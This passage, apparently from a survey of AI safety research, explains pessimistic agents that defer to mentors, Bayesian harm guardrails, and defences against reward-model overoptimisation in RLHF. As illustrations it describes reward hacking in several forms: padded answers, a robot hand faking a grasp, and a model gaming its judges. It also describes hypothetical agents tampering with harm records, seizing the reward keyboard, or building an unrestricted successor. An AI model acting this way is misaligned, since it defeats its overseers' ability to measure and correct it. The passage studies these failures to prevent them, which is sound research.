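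Freedman and colleagues also prove that if the person would choose the same route from either set, and the two kinds of error are equally common, the errors cancel out on average. The serious losses occurred when the robot considered the best route and the person did not. In one simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the best of these was long and crossed lava. A better route avoided the lava but stopped short of the goal. The robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected this route, so it inferred a badly wrong reward.

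## Planning for the worst plausible case: the pessimistic agent with a mentor

The Lavaland robot can predict where each route leads and is unsure only about what its designer wants. Most agents are also unsure what their actions will cause. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that plans for the worst case among its models of the world and sometimes hands the choice to a mentor. The mentor can be a person or a program already known to be safe. They wanted the agent to avoid disasters its designers never thought of and so could not forbid.

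### How the agent chooses a plan

A world-model gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, based on everything that has happened so far and the agent's next action. The agent gives each model a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It then ranks the models from most to least probable and keeps them, starting from the top, until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. If M_β is the set of models it keeps, the agent follows the plan

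π = argmax_π min_{ν in M_β} V_ν(π)

Here V_ν(π) is the reward that plan π would earn on average if model ν were right, with later rewards counting for less. Rewards and values are between 0 and 1. The agent chooses the plan with the best worst case, as the Lavaland robot did with routes.

Suppose the agent has three models and two plans.

| World-model | Belief | Value of novel plan | Value of familiar plan |
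|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 |

If β is 0.90, the agent needs to keep only models A and B, whose combined weight is 0.95. The novel plan is worth at least 0.8 under both, so the agent chooses it. If β is 0.96, the agent must also keep C. The novel plan's worst value is then 0, so the agent chooses the familiar plan.

An agent that maximised average reward would value the novel plan at 0.83 and choose it regardless of β. At the other extreme, an agent that considered every conceivable model would find one that predicts disaster for almost any plan. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

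### When the mentor decides

With β at 0.96, the agent never tries the novel plan, so it may never find out whether C is right. Letting it explore freely would be dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, showed that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment ends up destroyed or incapacitated, because it eventually has to try everything. The pessimistic agent leaves exploration to the mentor, and at each step it decides as follows whether to defer:

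1. It draws one world-model at random, in proportion to its beliefs, and in the same way draws one model of how the mentor behaves.
2. It calculates X, the value of the mentor's behaviour in that world, and Y, the worst-case value of its own best plan.
3. It draws a random positive number Z and defers if X is greater than Y + Z. It also defers whenever Y is zero.

Suppose β is 0.96, the agent expects the mentor to follow the novel plan, and Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The familiar plan gives a Y of 0.5. If the agent draws model A, X is 0.9, so it defers if Z is below 0.4, which happens 20 per cent of the time. If it draws B, it defers 15 per cent of the time, and if it draws C, it never defers. Overall, it defers about 18 per cent of the time.

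Suppose the mentor then follows the novel plan and it works, and that this outcome was ten times less probable under C than under A or B. C's weight drops to about 0.5 per cent, so A and B together now cover more than 96 per cent. If the values in the table still hold, the agent will take the novel plan itself next time.

### Three guarantees and what they assume

Cohen and Hutter proved three results about this agent:

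- **Performance.** With probability 1, the value of the agent's own plan eventually at least approaches the value of the mentor's.
- **Independence.** The probability that it defers goes to zero.
- **Respect for precedent.** For any event that is simple enough to compute, a high enough β makes it as unlikely as the designer likes that the agent will ever be the first to cause it. If the mentor never causes the event either, it probably never happens.

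The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5, and the mentor chooses between them by flipping a fair coin. In the long run the pessimistic agent picks heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

The proof of the third result uses an imaginary twin of the true world-model, which makes the same predictions as the true model until some event E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the two, so the twin's weight remains a fixed fraction c_E of the true model's weight. The models the agent leaves out have a combined weight below 1 − β. If the twin's weight is greater than 1 − β, the twin must be in the set the agent considers, and any plan that would now cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore picks another plan, or defers to the mentor if every plan has a worst-case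 value of zero.

Misleading evidence could still push the truth's weight down, and the twin's with it. But the chance that the truth's weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most one in a hundred, and the same holds for any other fraction. This leads to the bound

P(the agent is ever the first to cause E) ≤ (1 − β) / (c_E × w)

where w is the prior weight of the true model. Suppose w and c_E are both one in a thousand. To keep the risk below 1 per cent, β must be at least 0.99999999. If the mentor acts alone at first, until the truth has half of the total weight, 0.999995 is enough.

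The designer needs only an upper limit on how hard E is to compute. Nobody has to describe E to the agent or be able to recognise it when it happens. Cohen's post about the agent (2020), which has the same title as the paper, gives "Everyone is probably about to be dead" as an example of such an event.

All three results assume realisability, meaning that the true world is among the agent's world-models. The performance results also need a correct model of the mentor. Cohen and Hutter can make the first assumption nearly harmless by including every computable world, but then the agent needs unlimited computation. They also assume that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some fixed positive value. Otherwise Y could keep returning to zero and the agent might never stop deferring. According to Cohen's post, violating this last assumption would affect only the performance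 results.

### Putting a number on the danger

The pessimistic agent never estimates how likely an action is to do harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives an upper limit on that probability, which a guardrail can use to block actions proposed by another AI system. The paper assumes that one of several theories of the world is right, but nobody knows which. Relying on the majority could mean rejecting the right theory, but the highest estimate of harm from any of the theories is never lower than the right theory's estimate.

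A large enough set of theories will include one that predicts every action is deadly, so the guardrail uses only plausible theories. It keeps a theory if that theory's weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all the more probable ones. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among those kept. When it is, the highest estimate of danger among the kept theories is a valid upper limit for every action at every step.

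Suppose models A, B and C give the novel plan a 1, 2 and 90 per cent chance of doing harm. If α is 0.1, the guardrail drops C because its weight is below the required 0.10, and the limit is 2 per cent. If α is 0.04, C stays and the limit is 90 per cent. The weighted average over all three models is 5.7 per cent. A guardrail that blocks anything above 10 per cent would therefore allow the plan if it used the average or the higher α, and block it if it used the lower α.

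Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler rule for independent data, which agents rarely have. The rule picks the theory with the highest product of weight and harm probability, here C, and uses that theory's harm probability as its estimate. After enough data this estimate is never too low, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

Both rules were tested on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten known yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features pay, so there are 1,024 hypotheses about what the list contains. The machine explodes if a reward is too high, which makes the most profitable levers the most dangerous. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it performed about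 as well as a guardrail that used the average, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse.

Each hypothesis had a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem's guarantee applies here only at very cautious settings, with α below about 0.001. For 95 per cent confidence, α must be below 0.00005. At high values of α, the limit was still above the true probability of harm more often than the theorem guarantees, but it was usually too low for actions with a 50 per cent chance of an explosion.

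This approach doesn't need a mentor and can be added to any agent, but it doesn't guarantee good performance. It also needs data about harm, which Cohen and Hutter's agent does not. An agent may make such data unreliable by tampering with how harm is recorded. Until the recording first fails, the theories "harm has occurred" and "harm has been recorded" fit the data equally well. If α is small enough, the guardrail probably keeps both theories. It can then block even an initial attempt at tampering, if the first theory counts tampering as harm.

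### When a mistake cannot be undone

Cohen and Hutter's performance result compares the agent with the mentor from whatever position the agent is in at the time. An agent that has crashed a car therefore only has to do as well as a mentor would after the same crash. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use a stricter comparison, in which the agent and the mentor start in the same position and each act for T steps. The agent's regret is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's.

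Their "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why the agent needs help. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and on its own the agent can't tell which is which until it's too late to correct a wrong choice. In Plaut and colleagues' comparison, an agent that chooses wrongly then falls T − 1 points behind a mentor who chose correctly, while in the older comparison it loses nothing from then on.

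Their agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations. This approach relies on an assumption they call local generalisation: if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the extra risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, the two spots have to count as far apart in the measure of distance.

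At each step, a learned predictor of the mentor's behaviour proposes an action. The agent finds the nearest stored example in which the mentor took that action. If the distance is at most ε, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, copies the mentor's action and stores the new example. It also occasionally asks at random, which improves the predictor.

If n numbers describe each situation, the regret and the number of questions both grow roughly in proportion to

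T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

or more slowly. This is less than proportional to T, so the average regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks both go to zero. Plaut and colleagues believe theirs is the first such guarantee for irreversible mistakes and an unlimited number of possible situations. But it improves on asking every time only very slowly. For a million steps, the expression is about 32,000 with one dimension and 534,000 with ten, before any constant factors.

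Unlike Cohen and Hutter, Plaut and colleagues prove how fast the agent learns, and they need no weights over all computable worlds. But they assume that the agent can measure distances between situations perfectly, which is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and that the mentor's policy belongs to a known and fairly simple class. Their agent learns only from the mentor's answers and ignores rewards, so it cannot discover that heads gives a higher reward than tails. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

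### A simpler pessimist

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a similarly cautious agent that simply maximises average reward. The real rewards are still between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose.

If C now predicts −L for the novel plan instead of 0, the plan's average value becomes 0.83 − 0.05L. With L at 10, that is 0.33, so the agent prefers the familiar plan, which is worth 0.5. If the familiar plan were not available, the agent would defer to a mentor once L reached 37, because it defers whenever its best available value is −1 or less. It also defers to a randomly chosen mentor at random times, but does so less often as it learns.

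This agent can have several mentors, and it learns to do about as well as the best of them. Over T steps, the number on which it falls noticeably short grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), which is about 10,000 in a million steps, ignoring constant factors. Cohen and Hutter had not proved a rate. However, this result also compares the agent and its mentors from the agent's current position.

The safety result is also stronger. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that determines whether E has just happened. If L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where C is now a fixed constant and not the third model, then with certainty the agent never causes E before a mentor does. The required L doesn't depend on how complex the environment is, but it doubles with each extra bit in K(E), so ten more bits multiply it by 1,024.

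A larger L also means more deferring. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps on which the agent defers to a mentor because of low confidence is at most L ln(1/w)/(1 − γ), where w is the prior weight on the truth and γ is the factor by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. With L at 1,000, γ at 0.99 and w at one in a thousand, this worst-case limit is about 690,000 steps.

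### Approximating an agent that nobody can run

None of these Bayesian agents can run in full. Cohen and Hutter's is practical only with a very simple class of world-models, and in his post Cohen calls it "definitely not tractable" in general. He also worries that any approximation good enough to be useful might lose the safety results. He suggests replacing the ranked list of models with an adversary that searches for a simple world-model that fits everything seen so far but makes the agent's plan look bad.

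Some working programs use the same general idea. *Pessimistic Agents*, a code repository by j-bernardi, replaces the world-models with a range of estimates of how much reward each action will bring, and the agent acts on a low estimate. *Learning to be Cautious* trains an ensemble of neural networks to represent uncertainty about the reward and builds a policy robust to that uncertainty. The policies were cautious in every task tested, without task-specific safety tuning. But the precedent theorem requires a twin for every event of concern, and a handful of networks is unlikely to include one that predicts disaster after an event absent from their training data.

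Another route is to train one network to approximate the whole Bayesian calculation. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for Scientist AI, a design from LawZero. The network predicts the probability that statements about the world are true, and a guardrail withholds an output if its predicted harm exceeds the harm of withholding it by too much. The paper proves, under assumptions about training, that the process is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically hides danger. The proof does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation. The predictor also averages over theories instead of using the most cautious plausible one, so if C has a 5 per cent chance of being right, it gets only 5 per cent of the weight.

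Current language models would be a poor substitute for such a predictor. According to *Latent Coherence* (2026), earlier studies found that the models' probability judgements break simple rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to one.

### How high to set β

Even with unlimited computation, a designer would not know which β is safe, because the bound depends on the prior weights of the true world and its twin, and nobody knows either weight. Complicated events have twins with low weights, so they need a higher β. A program that detects "everyone is probably about to be dead" from an agent's observations could be very long, even though the phrase is simple in English. The program's length also depends on the programming language, much as the narrowest concept of a burrito depended on how the system recorded toxin.

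A high β makes the agent slower to act and less likely to outdo its mentor. Cohen says the agent might never become particularly superhuman if β is high enough to be safe. The paper argues, more optimistically, that people very often miss patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real, and that a 99 per cent pessimistic agent should be able to exploit them. This is plausible, but the safety calculation above required a β of 0.99999999, and far fewer useful patterns are that certain.

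Cohen thinks a much lower β would be enough to prevent some important failures. In his example, people at a computer in Oxford type in an agent's rewards. The agent might hypothesise that its reward depends on how satisfied these people are, or that it depends only on which keys someone presses. Under the second hypothesis, the best plan could be to seize the keyboard by force. If the first is also in the set, that plan has a low worst-case value, because it would leave the people very dissatisfied. Both hypotheses could be fairly probable, so β need not be extreme. Cohen and Hutter present this only as an informal argument.

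Like the Lavaland robot, these agents can't tell a good surprise from a bad one. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that their agent may be unable to achieve a result that requires more skill than any mentor has. Even a time step can count as novel to the agent. Step one million is easy to describe and has never happened before, so with a large enough L the agent would defer then even if nothing else had changed.

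Guardrails face a related limit. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that if no algorithm can decide which outputs break a policy, any guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones, so better engineering cannot remove all of its false alarms. The theorem doesn't establish how common such cases are in practice, so a guard could still be useful.

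### Mentors who do not recognise danger

A mentor may fail to notice that a series of actions is leading to disaster, which is a serious problem for systems that rely on a human to watch and intervene. The mentor's task is easier in Cohen and Hutter's design, because the mentor has to act safely but doesn't have to recognise danger in someone else's plan. A person who could never recognise the danger in a design for a new pathogen can still be trusted not to create one by accident.

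That trust is weakest in unfamiliar situations, which is where the agent is most likely to defer. The mentor also takes over in a position the agent's earlier actions created. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers need to study whether mentors can stay safe under these conditions. If a mentor ever causes a disaster, that sets a precedent, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't repeat it.

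Slow disasters are another difficulty, because the theorem covers an event that happens as soon as the agent acts. Cohen notes in his post that "the agent takes an action that will probably cause E later" is also an event, so the theorem can cover it too. But predicting an action's distant effects may take far more computation than recognising E when it happens, and the earlier event may then fall outside the class that the theorem covers.

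Ebtekar and Cohen describe one such case. Their agent might build a successor that lacks its restrictions. A mentor who later takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

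## Cautious reward models in language-model training

RLHF trains a language model to produce text that the reward model scores highly, including kinds of text that no annotator has compared. Checking how long the scores stay reliable would require fresh human judgements throughout training, which are expensive to collect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human annotators with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth.

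The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and used the gold model to check the language model's answers.

### How true reward rises and then falls

They used two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes n answers, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

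They measured how far the answers had moved from the starting model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become, averaged over the answers the system now gives. If they are all ten times as probable as before, the divergence is ln 10, or 2.3. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the divergence, these curves fitted the true reward R:

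best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly it later falls. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the first formula, the true reward peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. At d = 4, or the best of about 24 million, the chosen answer is no better than a random one. The small model's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score will not notice the decline. Researchers call this divergence overoptimisation, or reward hacking. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 and found that it still fitted when they tested it up to 60,000.

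If the small model's errors were random noise, the true reward would rise more slowly than the score but wouldn't fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the training data. In their example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns that longer is always better. This is the same kind of overgeneralisation as "odd" in the number example, and searching for high scores leads to the cases where the learned rule is wrong.

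Larger reward models and more labels made the true reward fall less steeply. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance.

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimisation curve from reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the true reward. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length.

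Retraining the reward model on fresh labels during optimisation should help. If developers do this k times at equal distances, the formula predicts an extra true reward of βd ln k. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction but did not test it. Their set-up also leaves out labelling errors, because the gold model is right by definition.

### Staying close to the starting model

The usual safeguard is a penalty on distance. Training maximises

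score − τ ln(new probability of the answer / old probability)

where the developer chooses τ. If τ is 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as probable loses 0.3 points.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the true reward was no higher with the penalty than without it, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The penalty also leaves the language model less room to explore, according to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), because it applies to every departure from the starting model, including the improvements that training is meant to produce.

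How far is it worth going? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from the number of labels. If M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence and σ the standard deviation of true rewards, then

gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof treats optimisation as a choice among random draws from a bell curve, where the best of N draws is at most about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and about 2pM of these are relevant to the prompt. The labels say nothing about any other answer, so choosing one of those is no better than choosing at random.

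If p is 1 per cent and there are 300,000 comparisons, the limit is 4.2 standard deviations, and increasing the divergence beyond about 8.7 cannot raise it. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit only to 4.7.

The researchers tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the highest true reward closely followed the square root of ln M (R² = 0.992), while growth in proportion to M fitted badly (0.571). A plain ln M fitted almost as well (0.990), so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. The fit is surprising because, in the theory, a comparison gives no information about answers outside it, so a reward model can only memorise. The reward models in the experiment had to judge answers to new prompts.

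### Scoring by several reward models

A second family of safeguards combines the scores of several reward models trained on the same labels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining them: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a constant λ times the variance. The last two are pessimistic.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.1 × variance |
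|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 9, 8, 1 | 6 | 1 | 4.7 |
| C | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Averaging the scores selects B, while both cautious rules select A. Choosing A avoids a bad answer if the third model's low score for B is accurate, but rejects a good one if that score is wrong.

Now suppose C is a padded answer and all three models overrate padding. C then comes first under every rule, because the models agree.

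Under the cautious rules, the choice between A and B also depends on where each model's scale happens to start. If the third model's scores were all 10 points higher, it would predict the same preferences, but A would have scores of 5, 5 and 15, and B would have 9, 8 and 11. Both cautious rules would then favour B, and the mean would still favour B by one point. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevented such shifts in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small training penalty that keeps the two scores in each pair centred on zero.

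Coste and colleagues used a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the labels, to match how often human annotators disagree. With best-of-n sampling and reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final true reward over a single reward model by about 30 per cent with correct labels and about 75 per cent with a quarter reversed. The cautious rules showed no overoptimisation even when choosing the best of 12,500 answers, but using the ensemble's mean did lead to overoptimisation when some labels were wrong.

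Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small distance penalty (τ = 0.01). A single reward model needed a τ of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final true reward. The ensemble therefore allowed the language model to move further from its starting point and improve more in this experiment.

The measurements of disagreement help explain why. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, the variance among the five reward models grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean, but only about 20 per cent when training penalised this variance. Optimising the mean moved the language model towards answers like B.

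Running five reward models takes more compute than running one. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less compute, such as one shared network with several output layers, and reports that ensembles of small trainable add-ons have worked better against reward hacking than ensembles of output layers. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that even three output layers on one network reduced overoptimisation compared with a single reward model.

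### One formula behind the three rules

Developers had little guidance on which rule to use or how large to make λ. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They give each answer a range of possible rewards r, with a probability for each. An imaginary adversary can shift probability towards the low rewards, but pays τ times the KL divergence for doing so. The lowest score the adversary can reach is

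−τ ln(average of e^(−r/τ))

If τ is very large, shifting costs too much and the score is the mean. As τ approaches zero, the score approaches the minimum. If the possible rewards follow a bell curve, the formula reduces exactly to the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ, which is the third rule with λ = 1/(2τ). For answer B the formula and the third rule give these scores:

| τ | Formula | Mean − variance/(2τ) |
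|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.94 | 5.94 |
| 10 | 5.33 | 5.37 |
| 1 | 2.10 | −0.33 |

B therefore beats A, which always scores 5, when τ is above about 6.8. In the last row, the variance rule gives B less than the lowest of its three scores, which no weighted average of those scores could produce. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the rule as the default, since a few models give too little information about the shape of the distribution beyond its mean and variance. Even the variance is a rough estimate, with a typical error of about 71 per cent for five models.

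They suggest using the same τ here as in the distance penalty, so that λ no longer has to be chosen separately. A heavy distance penalty then makes the ensemble rule matter less, because all three rules approach the mean.

The formula penalises uncertainty because it assumes that errors will be unfavourable to the developer, which is reasonable when a language model is searching for high scores. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify the penalty. If a standard Bayesian account of choosing good answers replaces the adversary, the signs in the formula reverse and uncertainty raises the score. With τ at 1, B would get 8.2.

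The formula's results are only as accurate as the probabilities supplied to it. Ordinary training data give the same label to a preference shared by 51 per cent of people and one shared by 99 per cent, which makes a reward model's confidence less accurate. Hahami and colleagues suggest recording the annotator's confidence. Their work is theoretical and includes no training experiments, so it does not show whether the linked value of λ works better than one found by trial and error. The formula also gives 8 for answer C at every value of τ.

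### Errors that every model shares

Reward models that are about equally accurate on familiar data often disagree about which answer is best. Eisenstein and colleagues trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on familiar data, but two that came from different language models picked different best answers out of 16 more than half the time.

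Ensembles were more useful when their reward models were built on different starting models. For summaries of Reddit posts, researchers selected the best of many candidates and measured how often a larger reward model scored it above an ordinary summary. The rate was 85.3 per cent with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with an ensemble built on one starting model, and 90.0 per cent with an ensemble built on five. Using the minimum of the ensemble's scores generally worked less well than using the mean. In reinforcement learning, overoptimisation was least common with the ensemble built on five starting models, but it still occurred.

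Every member of the ensemble shared certain errors, and training amplified them:

- About 8 per cent of the assistant answers in the human data were lists. After training on the ensemble, about half were.
- Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, although the human data showed only a slight preference for longer ones.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary has less in it to get wrong.

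The reward models in an ensemble tend to disagree much more about close comparisons between familiar answers than about answers far from the training data, where they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Optimisation moves the language model towards these unfamiliar answers.

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic than Coste and colleagues partly because they used human labels and looked for specific faults in the text. Their choice of evaluator also mattered. A separate language model that had not seen the preference data detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model, which was trained on the same data as the ensemble and probably shared some of its errors.

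Adding reward models to an ensemble can help little when their errors are correlated. For example, if each model's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error of the average of k models has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5/k, which is 0.6 for five models and just over 0.5 for a thousand. Disagreement between the models can reveal only the part of the error they don't share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models reduces reward hacking, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that correlated judges increase the number of votes without increasing the information to match.

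Different recent language models also make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 of them multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

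In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model was trained in mathematics using the verdicts of several judge models. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, improved at first. Later, accuracy fell while the reward from the judges kept rising, because the model had found patterns of reasoning that most of the judges approved even when the solution was wrong. Training with a single judge led to the same late collapse.

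### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

With an ensemble, a bad answer gets a low score only if one of the members happens to give it one. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, search for such a reward model directly. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats two steps:

1. For each prompt, the language model writes 64 answers, and the current reward model selects the one it scores highest.
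2. Training lowers the score of that answer relative to a typical answer from the starting model, while penalising the reward model for wrong predictions of the human labels.

The result is close to the most pessimistic reward model that still fits the labels. It could penalise some answers like C. If annotators never compared heavily padded answers, the reward model can score them lower without mispredicting many labels. But for the same reason, PET can also penalise excellent answers of a kind that no annotator saw.

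Xu and colleagues tested PET on summarising Reddit posts, using 1-billion-parameter models. They measured how often a larger language model judged a generated summary better than one written by a person.

| Reward model | Distance penalty | Preferred to the human summary | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
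| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the distance penalty, training ruined the summaries with the ordinary reward model but not with the pessimistic one. The best results with each reward model were almost equal, so on this task PET replaced the distance penalty without improving much on it. Using both safeguards was worse than using either alone. The divergence of 114 shows that a language model can move very far from its starting point and still write good summaries, so distance alone is a poor measure of danger.

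PET did better at continuing film reviews in a positive tone, a task where the same program supplied the labels and measured the true result. Its continuations scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for the ordinary reward model with a distance penalty and 95.0 for the best rival method.

The advantage was less clear with best-of-n sampling. At 16 summaries per post, PET's success rate was 38.2 per cent and the ordinary reward model's was 28.4 per cent. At 128 summaries, the rates were 36.8 and 34.2 per cent. The ordinary model was still improving at that point, so the test may have stopped before overoptimisation set in.

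Xu and colleagues' guarantee assumes realisability, meaning that the class of reward models includes the true reward function. It covers only comparisons with ways of answering that are well represented in the labelled data. If every reward model in the class overrates padding, the one PET trains will too. The researchers lacked the computing power to test the method on much larger models, so it is unknown whether it works on them.

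### Which estimates of uncertainty to trust

Most cautious rules need an estimate of how uncertain the reward model's scores are. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to make this estimate. Two use ensembles, one of small output networks and the other of add-ons to the whole model. The third switches off random parts of a single network and measures how much the score changes. The fourth, a Bayesian linear head, keeps a probability distribution over the weights of the final layer.

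Each method gives every answer a score and a margin of error. A comparison counts as confident if the two answers' ranges don't overlap. With a margin of one standard deviation, the three models above give B a range of 6 ± 4.4, which includes A's score of 5, so the comparison is not confident. A good method's comparisons are often confident when it ranks the answers correctly and rarely confident when it doesn't.

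The Bayesian head did best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of output networks on one of the three training datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that leave the underlying model unchanged did much better when that model had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs than when it was a general language model, as in most earlier work. Gains diminished as models grew, up to 32 billion parameters, apparently because larger models were more often confident when wrong.

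Unlike an ensemble's margin, the Bayesian head's margin grows when an answer's features differ from the combinations in the labelled comparisons, much as the GeoQuery parser abstains on questions that its training examples don't determine. It could therefore give C a wide margin even if every plausible reward model scored it 8, as long as the features capture what is unusual about C. But the paper tested the estimates only on fixed sets of comparisons and didn't use them to train a language model. A method that ranks well on those sets could still fail if training pushes a language model towards answers that the method overrates with a narrow margin.

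*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) uses uncertainty estimates during training, though in grid worlds and simulated walking robots instead of language models. The method gives a reward less weight when an ensemble's estimates of future reward disagree or when simulated annotators disagree. It cut incidents of reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent and kept safety violations near zero when annotations contained up to 30 per cent noise. On tasks whose reward was already correct, its performance remained competitive with standard methods.

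Discounting for disagreement among annotators could do more harm when the annotators are real people, who may disagree about an answer because their tastes differ rather than because the reward is wrong. The method also assumes that errors in the reward are larger where disagreement is larger. The reward models agree about answer C, so C would keep its full reward unless the annotators disagreed about it.

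## When human labels can be trusted: the robot hand that only seemed to grasp

Discounting a reward when annotators disagree gives no protection when they all make the same mistake. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot whose task was to grasp objects. People watched videos of its attempts and chose the better ones. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluators were sincere, but they couldn't judge depth well enough from the video to see the gap between the hand and the object.

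*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues) describes the method. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one, calls them equal, or says they can't be compared. The system discards the pairs the person couldn't compare and uses the other answers for RLHF. In the experiments, people took three to five seconds on an average pair, and 900 answers were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips.

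The reward model assumes that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, so it never predicts a choice with more than 95 per cent confidence, however much better one clip is than the other. This accounts for occasional mistakes but not consistent ones. If someone prefers a convincing fake grasp every time, the reward model learns that fake grasps are good.

### Why caution keeps the mistake

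Either "the hand is holding the object" or "the hand looks, on camera, as if it is holding the object" could explain what the judges want. Both rules fit the labels until a judge has seen a fake grasp. A cautious learner would notice that the rules give different answers for fake grasps and ask the judges about them. Christiano and colleagues' system did something similar. It trained several reward models and showed people the pairs of clips for which the models' predictions differed most.

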